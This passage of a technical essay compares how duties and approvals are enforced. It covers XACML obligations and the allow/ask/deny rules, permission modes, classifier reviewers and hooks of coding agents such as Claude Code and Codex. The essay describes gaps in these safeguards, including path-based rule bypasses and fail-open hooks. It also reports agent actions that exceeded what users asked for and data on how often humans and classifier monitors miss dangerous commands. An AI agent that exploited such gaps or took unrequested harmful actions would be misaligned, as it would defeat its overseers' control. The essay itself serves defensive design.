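4. Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code? In the policy, which can also record the reason for the duty. Code still connects each class of actions to real operations. In the 2003 version, the policy editor offered only actions for which a programmer had registered an enforcer, so that administrators could not create policies that nothing would enforce.
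5. What happens if nobody does it? That depends on what the administrator has set up. A monitor can report the lapse, and Jung and colleagues let a policy name a penalty, which is a class of actions to take after a violation. Without a monitor or an enabler, an agent could skip the notice and nobody would know.

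## XACML: duties addressed to the enforcement point

KAoS can assign a duty to any agent, so an administrator has to set up a monitor or an enabler in case the agent ignores it. XACML assigns every duty to the policy enforcement point (PEP), which can delay an action until it has performed the duties attached to that action.

The committee that writes the standard settled on this gradually. The glossary of the first version, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), defines an obligation as an operation that "should be performed" when a decision is enforced, but does not name a performer. Version 3.0 adds "by the PEP". In *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012), a mailing-list exchange with Nick Duan and Andrea Margheri, Hal Lockhart, one of the committee's chairs, writes that members had disagreed since before version 1.0 about how much of the PEP's behaviour to prescribe.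 He says they prescribed little until version 2.0, which introduced the need to enforce obligations.

### From request to response

An XACML policy decision point (PDP) works from a standardized description of the request, which other components put together. For the install, the cycle in version 3.0 would go like this:

1. Administrators write policies and make them available to the PDP.
2. The agent requests the install, and the PEP intercepts the request.
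3. A translator called the context handler turns the request into a list of attributes of the agent, the host, the action and the circumstances.
4. If a policy depends on something the request lacks, such as whether the host is in production, the PDP asks the context handler for it. The context handler gets the value from a policy information point (PIP), which might be the company's inventory database.
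5. The PDP returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) or Indeterminate (it could not reach a decision). Obligations may come with a Permit or a Deny.
6. The PEP fulfils the obligations.
7. The PEP lets the install run or blocks it.

Step 6 comes before step 7, which works for a duty to log the request. It works less well for the notice to the security officer, because the install has not happened yet at step 6.

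### The install policy in ALFA

The basic unit of an XACML policy is the rule, which has a condition and an effect, either Permit or Deny. A policy groups rules, and a policy set groups policies. In version 1.0 only policies and policy sets could contain obligations, but in version 3.0 rules can contain them too.

XACML's XML is long-winded, so many people write it in a shorthand called ALFA. Following the syntax in Axiomatics' *Obligations and advice*, a page of documentation from a company that sells authorization software, the install policy could look like this:

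```
policy productionInstall {
  target clause Attributes.action == "install"
  apply firstApplicable

  rule approved {
    permit
    condition booleanOneAndOnly(Attributes.operatorApproved)
    on permit {
      obligation Duties.logInstall {
        Attributes.logHost = Attributes.hostId
      }
      obligation Duties.notifyOfficer {
        Attributes.recipient = Attributes.officerAddress
        Attributes.withinMinutes = 10
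      }
    }
  }

  rule notApproved {
    deny
    on deny {
      advice Duties.reasonForDeny {
        Attributes.message = "No operator has approved this install"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The words `on permit` stand for the XML attribute FulfillOn, which specifies the effect that triggers the obligation. Each obligation's arguments are listed under it. The PDP replaces `Attributes.officerAddress` with the actual address before it sends the obligation, so the PEP receives the obligation's name and fixed values.

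The officer's address may be missing from the company's records. If the policy marks the address as required, the whole rule becomes Indeterminate, and a cautious PEP will block the install. Otherwise, the PDP drops the empty argument and sends a duty to notify with no recipient, a case the PEP's programmer must have anticipated.

### Which duties reach the PEP

When several policies apply to one request, a combining algorithm determines the decision. Under deny-overrides, for example, a single Deny overrides any number of Permits. The algorithm also affects which obligations the enforcement point receives, because an obligation passes from a rule to its policy, and then to the policy set, only while the result at each level matches the final decision.

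Suppose the operations department's policy permits the install and requires a log entry, while the security department's policy permits it and requires the notice. Under deny-overrides, the PDP has to check both policies before it can return Permit, so it sends both duties to the PEP. Under permit-overrides, one Permit is enough, so a PDP that starts with the operations policy can stop there without sending the notice requirement to the PEP. OASIS recommends an ordered algorithm, such as ordered-deny-overrides, wherever such variation is unacceptable.

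XACML also drops the duties attached to a policy whose decision is overridden. If the security policy denies the install and requires an alert, but the operations policy's decision prevails, the PEP is not told to send the alert. KAoS, by contrast, collects every obligation that a permitted install triggers, whichever policy permitted it. An XACML administrator can get a similar effect by attaching the notice to the outermost policy set, whose result is always final.

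A policy writer can easily put a duty where it can never take effect. The example rule in Axiomatics' documentation denies access to a patient's record when no care relation exists, but it also lists duties under `on permit` to notify the patient and log the access. A rule whose effect is Deny never returns Permit, so a PDP that follows the standard exactly would never send either duty.

### Deny unless discharged

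Version 3.0 requires a conforming PEP to deny access unless it understands and can discharge every obligation that comes with the decision. XACML's obligations are best known for this rule, which came up again in the 2026 debate over AuthZEN, a newer authorization standard.

XACML's rule requires the PEP to understand a duty before allowing the action it is attached to. Suppose the security department adds a duty to back up the host before each install, and nobody updates the PEP. A lot of software ignores fields it doesn't recognize, and would carry on installing without backups. A PEP that follows XACML's rule blocks all installs until a programmer adds support for the new duty. This is inconvenient, but the department can rely on no install going ahead without a backup.

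The rule is less absolute than it sounds. OASIS states it in a background chapter that it labels non-normative, meaning that the chapter explains the standard but doesn't bind anyone. The binding text describes three kinds of PEP, which differ in what they do when things go wrong:

| Response from the PDP | Base PEP | Deny-biased PEP | Permit-biased PEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, and the PEP can discharge every duty | Allows | Allows | Allows |
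| Permit, but the PEP cannot discharge a duty | Must not allow | Blocks | Allows |
| Deny, but the PEP cannot discharge a duty | Unclear | Blocks | Allows |
| NotApplicable or Indeterminate | Undefined | Blocks | Allows |

A permit-biased PEP lets the install run even if it can do neither the logging nor the notice, because it permits access on any decision other than Deny. The company in the example would therefore want a deny-biased PEP, which fails closed in every row.

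The "unclear" entry comes from odd drafting. After a Deny with obligations, a base PEP "shall deny access only if" it can discharge them. Read literally, this means that a PEP that has to log each refusal may not refuse anything while the log is down. Margheri, a student at the University of Florence who was working on a formal semantics for XACML, asked the mailing list what happens when a PEP cannot discharge the obligations attached to a Permit or a Deny. Lockhart answered only for Permit. He said that the PEP must not allow access, but that the PDP's decision is still Permit because the PDP cannot detect that the PEP could not comply.

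### Duties that fall due after access

The binding text lets the PEP permit access if it "can and will" discharge the obligations, so a commitment to discharge them is enough. If the PEP had to finish every duty before granting access, it could never permit an install that required a later notice.

What counts as a sufficient commitment is up to each organization. Lockhart pointed out that a duty to destroy data after a certain number of days is extremely common, although nobody can truly know that a future event will occur. The PEP can only take every step that is possible now. A duty to send an email might mean any of these:

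- The PEP has sent the email and received a digitally signed acknowledgement.
- The PEP has sent the email.
- The PEP has put the email in a queue.
- The PEP has stored a durable record of the intention to send it, and a backed-up process will send it when it can.

Lockhart thought that few organizations would choose the signed acknowledgement or the durable record, and saw little practical difference between sending and queueing.

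The PEP could queue the notice before it lets the agent start the install. This turns a post-obligation into a pre-obligation that the PEP can enforce, because it can block the install if the queue is unavailable. The officer still might not receive the notice within ten minutes, because the mail server could fail afterwards. And if the install fails, the PEP could send notice of an install that never happened, unless it waits for the result before releasing the notice.

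XACML does not check later whether the PEP has carried out a duty. The cycle ends when the PEP grants or refuses access, and the PEP never reports back to the PDP. For a duty that falls due later, the rule therefore depends only on what the PEP is able and programmed to do at the moment of access.

### Approval as an obligation

In the ALFA policy above, approval is a condition on a permission, as it was in Ponder. An XACML policy could also permit the install and attach an obligation called `obtainApproval`. A deny-biased PEP would then have to ask an operator and wait. If the operator refused or never answered, the PEP could not discharge the duty, so it would block the install. Ponder's obligations could not express this arrangement.

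This makes the approval rule a genuine pre-obligation, with the PEP as the duty bearer, though the operator still has no duty to reply.

The drawback is that the PDP returns Permit before anyone has decided whether the install should run. In the 2012 exchange, Duan complained that nothing stops people from defining this kind of obligation, which makes the real permit or deny decision inside the PEP. Lockhart agreed that policy logic is best kept in the policies, because programs that analyse policies cannot examine logic contained in an obligation's meaning. Lockhart also had some sympathy for implementers who use such obligations because they can't change the systems around them.

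A policy can also treat the approval as missing information. If it requires a value for `operatorApproved` and the request has none, the PDP can return Indeterminate with a missing-attribute status code and name the attribute. The PEP may then ask an operator and resubmit the request with the answer, but the standard does not require it to.

### Advice

Under strict enforcement, failure to carry out a minor duty can stop important work. Duan ran into this with a policy that required an email whenever the PEP permitted access. When the mail server was down, the PEP had to refuse access, even though the email was not essential.

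Lockhart's answer was to express the email as advice, a construct OASIS had added in version 3.0. Advice has the same structure as an obligation, with an identifier, arguments and an effect to which it applies, but the PEP may safely ignore it. In the install policy, the explanation for a refusal is advice, so the refusal stands even if the PEP can't display the explanation.

The committee's members did not all have the same use in mind for advice. Lockhart described it as a way to specify actions that are desired but not required. A member named Erik had proposed it in 2008 as a way to give extra information about a decision, such as the reason for a refusal, rather than to ask the PEP to do anything. If a PEP ignores an explanation, the agent may not learn why it was refused, but if it ignores advice to notify the security officer, a change to a production server goes unreported.

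### What an obligation means, and whether it is one

XACML defines how to attach, select and deliver an obligation, but it does not define any specific obligations. The policy's author and the PEP's programmer have to agree on what `logInstall` and `notifyOfficer` mean. If the company bought a new PEP from another vendor, that PEP would not recognize either name, and under the deny rule it would block every install until someone programmed it to handle both.

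Duan thought this undermined the whole feature. Duan argued that the PDP cannot make the PEP do anything, so implementers decide how the PEP behaves. Duan also objected that obligations bring local business matters into what is supposed to be a central access policy, and asked whether the committee should remove obligations and advice from the standard.

Lockhart replied that the PEP cannot make the PDP use the right policies either, so by the same argument one could distrust every part of the system. Duties such as destroying personal data often come from the top of an organization or from the law, so they are not local. The vagueness was partly deliberate, because Lockhart thought it was a mistake to write detailed standards for technology that people did not yet understand well.

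Lockhart's replies justify keeping the feature, but they don't remove its drawback. A reader can learn from the install policy that the officer is owed a notice, but has to read the PEP's code to find out whether `withinMinutes = 10` has any effect.

In the 2008 discussion of Erik's proposal, another critic, who signed as Daniel, accepted the mechanism but objected to its name. Daniel wrote in *The new advice "obligation"* that "'obligation' was a bad choice of a term to start with". Daniel thought that a decision is more than a yes or no, and that separate profiles or individual implementations should define what the additional parts mean. In Daniel's view, XACML should give those parts a neutral name and not prescribe what a PEP does with them.

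Some later uses support Daniel. In one OASIS profile, a companion specification that adapts XACML to a particular purpose, obligations tell a component called the Dynamic Attribute Authority which additional attributes to add to a request. These obligations supply data rather than require an act such as logging or notifying. The deny rule supports keeping the old name, because a deny-biased PEP cannot go ahead without honouring the obligations it receives, while many other duties that people call obligations can be ignored.

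Another OASIS specification adds an Obligation and Advice Authority, which determines duties separately from the PDP's decision on access. The stated aim is to make duties easier to manage. This separation could also help when a notice depends on which policy the PDP happens to evaluate first.

### Remembering what happened last time

Standard XACML does not record whether anyone has fulfilled a duty. *Towards a Full Support of Obligations In XACML*, by El Kateb, ElRakaiby and colleagues, gives the example of a nurse who must send the treating doctor a report after each access to a patient's data. If the nurse never sends it, nothing in the standard stops the next access.

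Their extension, OB-XACML, gives each obligation a state. An obligation is inactive until something triggers it, then active, and finally fulfilled or violated. A separate state covers obligations that the person fulfilled late. An obligation manager tracks each obligation as the application runs, using a timer for deadlines, and stores every change in the PIP. The PDP can then look up a past violation just as it looks up a host's location.

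The PEP treats duties differently according to when they fall due:

- **Pre-obligations:** the PEP waits for all of them, and denies access if anyone violates one.
- **Ongoing obligations:** a violation revokes access that the PEP has already granted.
- **Post-obligations:** a violation has no effect on the current access, but the record can affect later decisions.

With this extension, the company could give the maintenance agent itself the duty to notify the officer. If ten minutes pass without a notice, the timer marks the duty as violated, and a condition in the policy can deny the agent's next install. Xu and Fong proposed this kind of penalty, and here the PIP stores the record of the violation. Because late fulfilment has its own state, the policy could penalize a notice at minute twelve less than no notice at all.

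The record also means that a user who has signed a web application's terms need not sign them again, because the PDP can check that the earlier duty was fulfilled.

El Kateb and colleagues built the extension for an online auction system written in Java, with 122 classes. They report no measurements of its speed and list the effect of the extra messages on performance as future work. To detect fulfilment, the obligation manager watches for particular calls in the application's code, so it could confirm that the nurse had sent a report, but probably not that the report was any good.

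### Notices in the version 4.0 draft

A September 2024 OASIS draft of version 4.0 moves partway towards Daniel's neutral term. It replaces the separate XML elements for obligations and advice with `Notice`, whose `IsObligation` attribute shows which kind it is. Under the draft, a PEP that cannot fulfil an obligation should act according to its bias, as in the table above, though the draft repeats the blanket deny rule elsewhere.

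The committee has since split the standard in two. The main part, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), defines the concepts independently of XML, so that people can also write policies in formats such as JSON. The name XACML now refers only to the XML form, which OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) defines. ACAL keeps the deny rule and the two kinds of notice, obligation and advice. In one of its examples, a physician may write to a patient's record "provided an email is sent to the patient", so Duan's mail-server problem would arise there too.

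Both documents, dated 18 February 2026, are first committee drafts, an early stage in becoming an OASIS standard. The committee had only three voting members, according to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026), while the 2002 specification listed 22 contributors in addition to its editors.

### The five questions

1. Who must act? The PEP. An obligation has no standard field for any other duty bearer. El Kateb and colleagues add one, called `obligation-subject`.
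2. What triggers the duty? A Permit or Deny in response to an access request. A timer or a missed deadline can't trigger one by itself, as it can in Ponder.
3. What must that party do, and by when? Whatever the PEP's programmer has made the obligation's identifier mean. A policy can pass a deadline as an argument, but the standard attaches no meaning to it.
4. Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code? The policy contains its name, its arguments and the decision that makes it due. The code determines what the PEP actually does.
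5. What happens if nobody does it? If the PEP knows before access that it can't discharge the duty, a deny-biased PEP blocks the action and a permit-biased one allows it. If the failure comes after access, the standard provides no response, and without an extension such as OB-XACML the next request gets the same answer as the last.

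## Approval rules in coding agents: allow, ask and deny

An XACML policy can attach to its decision any duty that the PEP is programmed to perform. Today's coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, use rule languages that cannot express such duties. A rule can only allow a tool call, block it, or require someone's approval first.

### Four rule languages

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GitLab Duo is the AI assistant in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. Anthropic's documentation, Google's *Policy engine*, OpenAI's *Rules* and GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describe the approval rules for these tools.

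| Product | Decisions | Which rule wins | What else a rule can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | allow, ask, deny | Any matching deny, then any matching ask, then allow, however specific each is | The tool, and a pattern for its command, file path, web domain or another input |
| Gemini CLI | `allow`, `ask_user`, `deny` | The highest priority; administrators' rules outrank users' rules, which outrank the defaults | Conditions on the tool, its inputs, the calling agent and the mode; a priority; a message to show on refusal; a switch that lets commands redirect output |
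| Codex | `allow`, `prompt`, `forbidden` | The most restrictive match | The opening words of a command; a reason; examples for testing the rule |
| GitLab Duo | Always Allow, Always Ask, Always Deny | Project, then group, then default; a project can only match or tighten its group's rule | The tool |

Most entries in the last column narrow which calls a rule applies to. No entry specifies an action that somebody must perform, who must perform it or a deadline. The nearest equivalent is free text. An administrator could write "notify the security officer within ten minutes" as the reason in a Codex rule, and Codex might display it in the approval prompt, but nothing would check whether anyone had sent the notice. Gemini CLI's refusal message serves the same purpose as the explanation that XACML sends as advice.

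Precedence rules determine whether an administrator can write exceptions. In Gemini CLI, a high-priority `allow` for test servers can override a general `deny` on installs. In Claude Code and Codex, the ban would still apply, so the administrator has to write a narrower one. GitLab, whose feature is still in beta, is inconsistent about tools with no rule. Its defaults require approval for any tool that writes or deletes, but it also states that a tool without a rule at any level is always allowed.

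### The install in Claude Code

Suppose the company installs packages with a command called `hostctl`, sends notices with one called `notify-officer`, and gives its payment servers names that start with `pay-`. An administrator could write these rules, in which Bash is the tool that runs shell commands:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(hostctl install pay-*)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(hostctl install *)"],
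    "allow": ["Bash(hostctl status *)", "Bash(notify-officer *)"]
  }
}
```

The agent now requests `hostctl install web-01 nginx`. Following the order that Anthropic gives, Claude Code handles the call like this:

1. It runs any hooks that the company has set up. A hook can block the call, but it cannot override a deny or ask rule.
2. It looks for a matching deny rule. There is none, because `web-01` is not a payment server.
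3. It looks for a matching ask rule and finds one, so it shows the command to the user and waits.
4. If the user says yes, the command runs. If the user says no, it doesn't.

If no ask rule had matched, Claude Code would have applied the session's permission mode and then the allow rules. It stops at step 3, so a more specific allow rule for installs on `web-01` would make no difference.

The permission mode is a general setting for how much the agent may do unasked. In an interactive session, it affects the install as follows:

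| Mode | With the ask rule | With no matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks | Asks |
| acceptEdits (edits files freely) | Asks | Asks |
| plan (proposes changes first) | Asks | Usually sends the call to a classifier |
| auto | Asks | Sends the call to a classifier |
| dontAsk | Blocks | Blocks |
| bypassPermissions | Asks | Runs the command |

The classifier is a second language model that allows or blocks calls. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions now start in auto mode, so without the ask rule this model would normally review the install instead of a person. The classifier blocks production deployments by default, but the user's original request can clear the block if it was for that exact action, in effect serving as the approval.

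The ask rule covers only part of the company's first duty. The policy requires an operator to approve the install, but the rule can't specify who approves. The approval request goes to whoever is running the session, who may be the developer who told the agent to install the package.

Allow, ask and deny rules cannot express the other two duties. No rule can require a log entry. The allow rule for `notify-officer` lets the agent send the notice without interruption, but an agent that never sends it breaks no rule. The company could put both duties in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of its work. Anthropic warns that these instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. Both duties would therefore depend on a well-behaved subject, as Ponder's obligations did. A hook could carry out either duty, but the duty would then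 be written in the hook's code rather than in a rule.

Claude Code matches approval rules against the text of a command, so a rule for a program does not apply when the agent calls that program by its full path. An extension called a mod can also approve calls that an ask or deny rule would have stopped, unless the company manages the settings centrally or the user signs in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

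### Is "ask" a pre-obligation?

PoCo, an earlier policy language from the University of South Florida, treats a request for confirmation as an obligation. Its monitor intercepts a program's actions and must try to carry out the obligations that policies propose in response. In *PoCo*, Ferguson, Albright and colleagues describe a policy against accidental deletion. When a program tries to delete a file, the monitor first asks the user to confirm. They class this request as a pre-obligation because the monitor cannot decide whether to allow the deletion until the user answers.

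The monitor must also follow the user's answer. Otherwise it might delete a file after the user had cancelled, or keep one after the user had confirmed. A PoCo policy can therefore fix the outcome so that no other policy can change it. PoCo also handles duties to be carried out later, such as logging each file after a program opens it.

PoCo's policies can also block each other's obligations by vote. In one of the paper's examples, a policy forbids pop-up windows within 100 seconds of the last one, while another requires a pop-up to confirm every file that a program opens. If the first policy blocks the pop-up, the monitor appears to fall back on the original request and open the file unconfirmed, unless another policy prevents it. Coding agents mostly do the opposite and block an action when they can't get the required confirmation.

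An ask rule in Claude Code fits the definition of a pre-obligation well. When a call matches the rule, the software must show a prompt, hold the call and follow the user's answer. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes an explicit ask rule as the user's "stated intent to be prompted for that action". The policy enforcement point (PEP) bears this duty, as it would the `obtainApproval` duty that an XACML policy could attach.

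An approval rule in these products contains only a decision and a pattern. In Dougherty and colleagues' model, the products return one of three decisions, and the set of obligations is always empty. Even "ask" places no duty on the agent, which requests a call in the same way as any other. If a GitLab user rejects a call, the agent may try a different approach or stop. The user has no duty to answer the request either.

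The two readings of "ask" differ on whether the software must prompt the user. If "ask" is only a condition on a permission, the software can block the call without showing a prompt, as Claude Code does in dontAsk mode. In an ordinary session, though, a user who wrote an ask rule and never saw the prompt would be right to report a bug.

"Ask" is therefore best understood as a single pre-obligation that the makers have built into the decision. Some modes switch it off. It binds only the enforcement software. An administrator can choose which calls trigger it, but cannot change what the software must do or add a second duty.

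Users can add an obligation informally, since most Claude Code approval prompts let them attach a comment to their answer. If the user says no, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal. If the user says yes, Claude Code runs the command and then passes the comment to the agent. "Yes, and tell the security officer" therefore gives the agent a post-obligation in plain English, but nothing enforces it. "Yes, but back up the host first" doesn't work, because the agent receives the comment only after the command has run.

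### When nobody can answer

Companies often run agents from scripts, with nobody watching. In these non-interactive runs, Google treats `ask_user` as `deny`. Claude Code also denies calls that need approval, unless the company has set up software to answer. GitLab gives the agent no tools at all when the service that looks up its rules has a persistent error.

This is failing closed, and it means a nightly maintenance job never installs a package. An administrator who needs the job to work has to make an exception. Gemini CLI lets a rule apply only to non-interactive runs, so the administrator could add a higher-priority `allow` rule for them. The install would then still require approval when somebody was present, but not in the unattended runs, which have the least supervision.

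If a user starts an interactive session and walks away, the prompt for the install stays open, but Claude Code sets a deadline for one kind of prompt. In auto or bypassPermissions mode, when the agent tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't respond, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such commands immediately, without asking, until the user sends a new message.

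The countdown provides the time window that Irwin and colleagues wanted for every obligation. If it expires, the agent cannot run the command, but the user has not breached any stated duty. An explicit ask rule for the same command removes the time limit.

### Approvals that outlast the call

If no ask rule covers the install and the session is in Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval by default. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to future sessions in the same code repository. In KAoS terms, this rule would be a waiver. The user who grants it is also the person who was supposed to do the checking, and may grant it just to get on with other work.

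An explicit ask rule is safer. In Claude Code, ask outranks allow, so the agent keeps prompting even if a saved approval matches the same call. Codex also saves approvals as allow rules, but an administrator's `prompt` rule takes precedence because it is more restrictive. Gemini CLI's "Allow for all future sessions" applies to the current mode and every more permissive one, although an administrator's `ask_user` rule should outrank it.

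Saved approvals are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. For many of these users, the default prompt had largely stopped working as a check, however they answered the remaining prompts.

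### When software answers for the person

Developers can build their own programs on top of Claude Code. When a tool call matches an ask rule, Claude Code passes it to `canUseTool`, a function in the developer's program. The function satisfies the rule whether it displays a dialog to an operator or returns "yes" every time.

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but a setting described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sends eligible requests to a second agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same calls still need approval. The second agent reads the exact request and a condensed record of the session, then returns a decision and its reasons. If it crashes or times out, the action does not run.

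The same company policy can therefore have different results in the two products. In Claude Code's auto mode, the ask rule for installs still prompts a person. In Codex, another model may approve the install. A company that requires a person to approve installs would have to restrict the choice of reviewer in a separate setting, which Codex lets administrators do.

A policy enforcement point (PEP) cannot make an operator read a request, but it can call a classifier and block the request unless the classifier returns a verdict. This makes the review enforceable, but it replaces the operator's approval that company policy required.

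Refusals by the Codex reviewer also create something closer to a real duty for the agent. Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. To enforce this, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, which resembles the penalties that Xu and Fong proposed. But the duty comes from Codex's instructions to the model, and the rule language cannot express it.

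### How carefully people review

The PEP can require someone to click "yes" before the install, but the click is useful only if that person has thought about the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The article does not explain how Anthropic measured this widely quoted figure or over what period. It is undated, but the feature it describes launched on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

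On 7 August 2026 Anthropic published a newer approval rate of 97%, again without a sample size or period. It argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone doesn't show whether users approve by reflex, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer doesn't get tired or bored, yet OpenAI reports that it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

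Anthropic's August article reports a better test, which measured how people respond to a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

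The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. But even the early rate is low, so showing people fewer prompts would not by itself make their approval reliable.

The study has limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and careful review is so large that the artificial setting probably doesn't explain all of it.

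Some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

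Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual prompts. It is easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a shell command, and many of those rejections are probably about preferences, not safety. Still, the contrast suggests that users consider a request more carefully when it presents a whole decision. For the install, the agent might ask about the package, the host and the reason together.

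The classifier does not fully replace an attentive operator. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which include the install in the example.

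### The five questions

1. Who must act? The enforcement software must ask. The answer comes from whoever is running the session, or from a program or model that stands in for that person. None of the four rule languages lets an administrator name the approver.
2. What triggers the duty? A tool call that matches the rule. The passing of time, a failed install or a refusal cannot trigger it.
3. What must that party do, and by when? It must hold the call, put the question and follow the answer. A rule cannot set a deadline.
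4. Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code? The rule states that the software must ask. The product's code determines what the prompt shows, and separate settings determine who answers it and whether the software asks at all.
5. What happens if nobody does it? The call waits or the software blocks it, so the duty fails closed. An approval that somebody gives without reading the request counts as a full discharge.

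## Hooks and audit logs in agent platforms

A hook can log the install and notify the security officer, whereas allow, ask and deny rules cannot make anyone do either. In Claude Code, a hook can be a shell command, a request to a web server, a call to a tool on a connected server, a question to a language model, or a second agent that investigates before it answers. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists the events that can trigger a hook.

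The agent doesn't choose whether a hook runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, suggests asking what would happen if the model ignored a rule once. A written instruction in CLAUDE.md is enough if the result would be annoyance, but the rule should be a hook if the result would be an incident. By that test, the company should use hooks for both the log entry and the notice.

Docker's *Hooks* suggests using hooks to log all tool calls to an audit file. Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop* describes hooks that can log, rewrite or block a call, or pause it for human approval. Suri (2026), writing for Microsoft about its Azure SRE Agent, presents hooks as a governance framework that can maintain audit trails.

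### Before a call, after it, and at the finish

These are the Claude Code events that matter most for the install:

| Event | When it occurs | What a hook can block | What a hook can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call runs | The call | The call's inputs, and whether Claude Code prompts the user |
| `PostToolUse` | After a call succeeds | Nothing, though it can halt the agent | The result that the agent sees |
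| `PostToolUseFailure` | After a call starts and then fails | Nothing, though it can halt the agent | Nothing, but it can add a comment to the error |
| `Stop` | When the agent finishes responding | The finish | Nothing, but it can give the agent further instructions |
| `SessionEnd` | When the session ends | Nothing | Nothing |

When the agent requests `hostctl install web-01 nginx`, Claude Code starts every matching `PreToolUse` hook in parallel. It sends each one the command, the session ID and an ID for the call. If the hooks return different decisions, a denial overrides all others. If no hook returns a decision, the permission rules apply as usual, so the user still sees the prompt from the ask rule.

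If the user says no, the install doesn't start, and neither `PostToolUse` nor `PostToolUseFailure` occurs. If the install succeeds, the `PostToolUse` hooks receive the same call ID and the result. The `Stop` hooks run after the agent writes its closing message.

### Two hooks for the install

An administrator could set up the log entry and the notice like this:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
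      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "if": "Bash(hostctl install *)",
        "command": "/opt/agent-hooks/log-install.sh",
        "args": [],
        "timeout": 10,
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }],
    "PostToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "if": "Bash(hostctl install *)",
        "command": "/opt/agent-hooks/notify-install.sh",
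        "args": [],
        "timeout": 60,
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The first script writes one line to a log, and blocks the install if it can't:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# log-install.sh
jq -c '{time: (now | todate), session_id, tool_use_id,
        command: .tool_input.command}' >> /var/log/agent-installs.jsonl || {
  echo "Install blocked: could not write the log entry." >&2
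  exit 2
}
```

The second sends the notice, and tells the agent if that fails:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# notify-install.sh
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if ! notify-officer "Agent ran: $command" >/dev/null; then
  echo "The notice to the security officer failed. Run notify-officer yourself." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

Exit code 2 blocks the install if it comes from the script that runs before the call. By the time the second script runs, the install has already happened, so Claude Code only shows the error message to the agent, which may not act on it. A stricter script could halt the agent instead and leave a person to deal with the missing notice.

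The administrator should put this configuration in the company's managed settings, because a developer can switch off other hooks for a single run with a command-line option. The scripts belong in a directory that only administrators can change.

Even then, the hooks do not match installs exactly. Claude Code runs them whenever it can't work out what a command does, so the officer may receive notices about commands that aren't installs. There are also several ways to miss a notice:

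- If the agent starts the install through Monitor, a separate tool that can also run shell commands, the logging hook runs but the notification hook does not.
- If the install changes the host and then reports an error, `PostToolUseFailure` occurs instead of `PostToolUse`. The administrator can fix this by adding the notification hook to both events.
- If the user presses Esc while the notification hook is running, Claude Code cancels it.

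### What happens when a hook fails

By default, most of Claude Code's hooks fail open. In version 2.1.295 and later, an administrator can change this for shell-command and web-request hooks by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. For the logging hook, the setting makes this difference:

| What the hook does | Default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 0 and no output | Call continues | Call continues |
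| Exits with code 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Crashes with code 1 or another code, and no output | Call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Can't start, for example because the script is missing | Call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Reaches its time limit | Call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Prints output that Claude Code can't parse as JSON | Call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |

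When a hook fails, the call by default continues to the permission rules, so the failure doesn't remove the approval prompt. There are exceptions, such as on Windows computers without Git Bash, where some failed hooks block the call.

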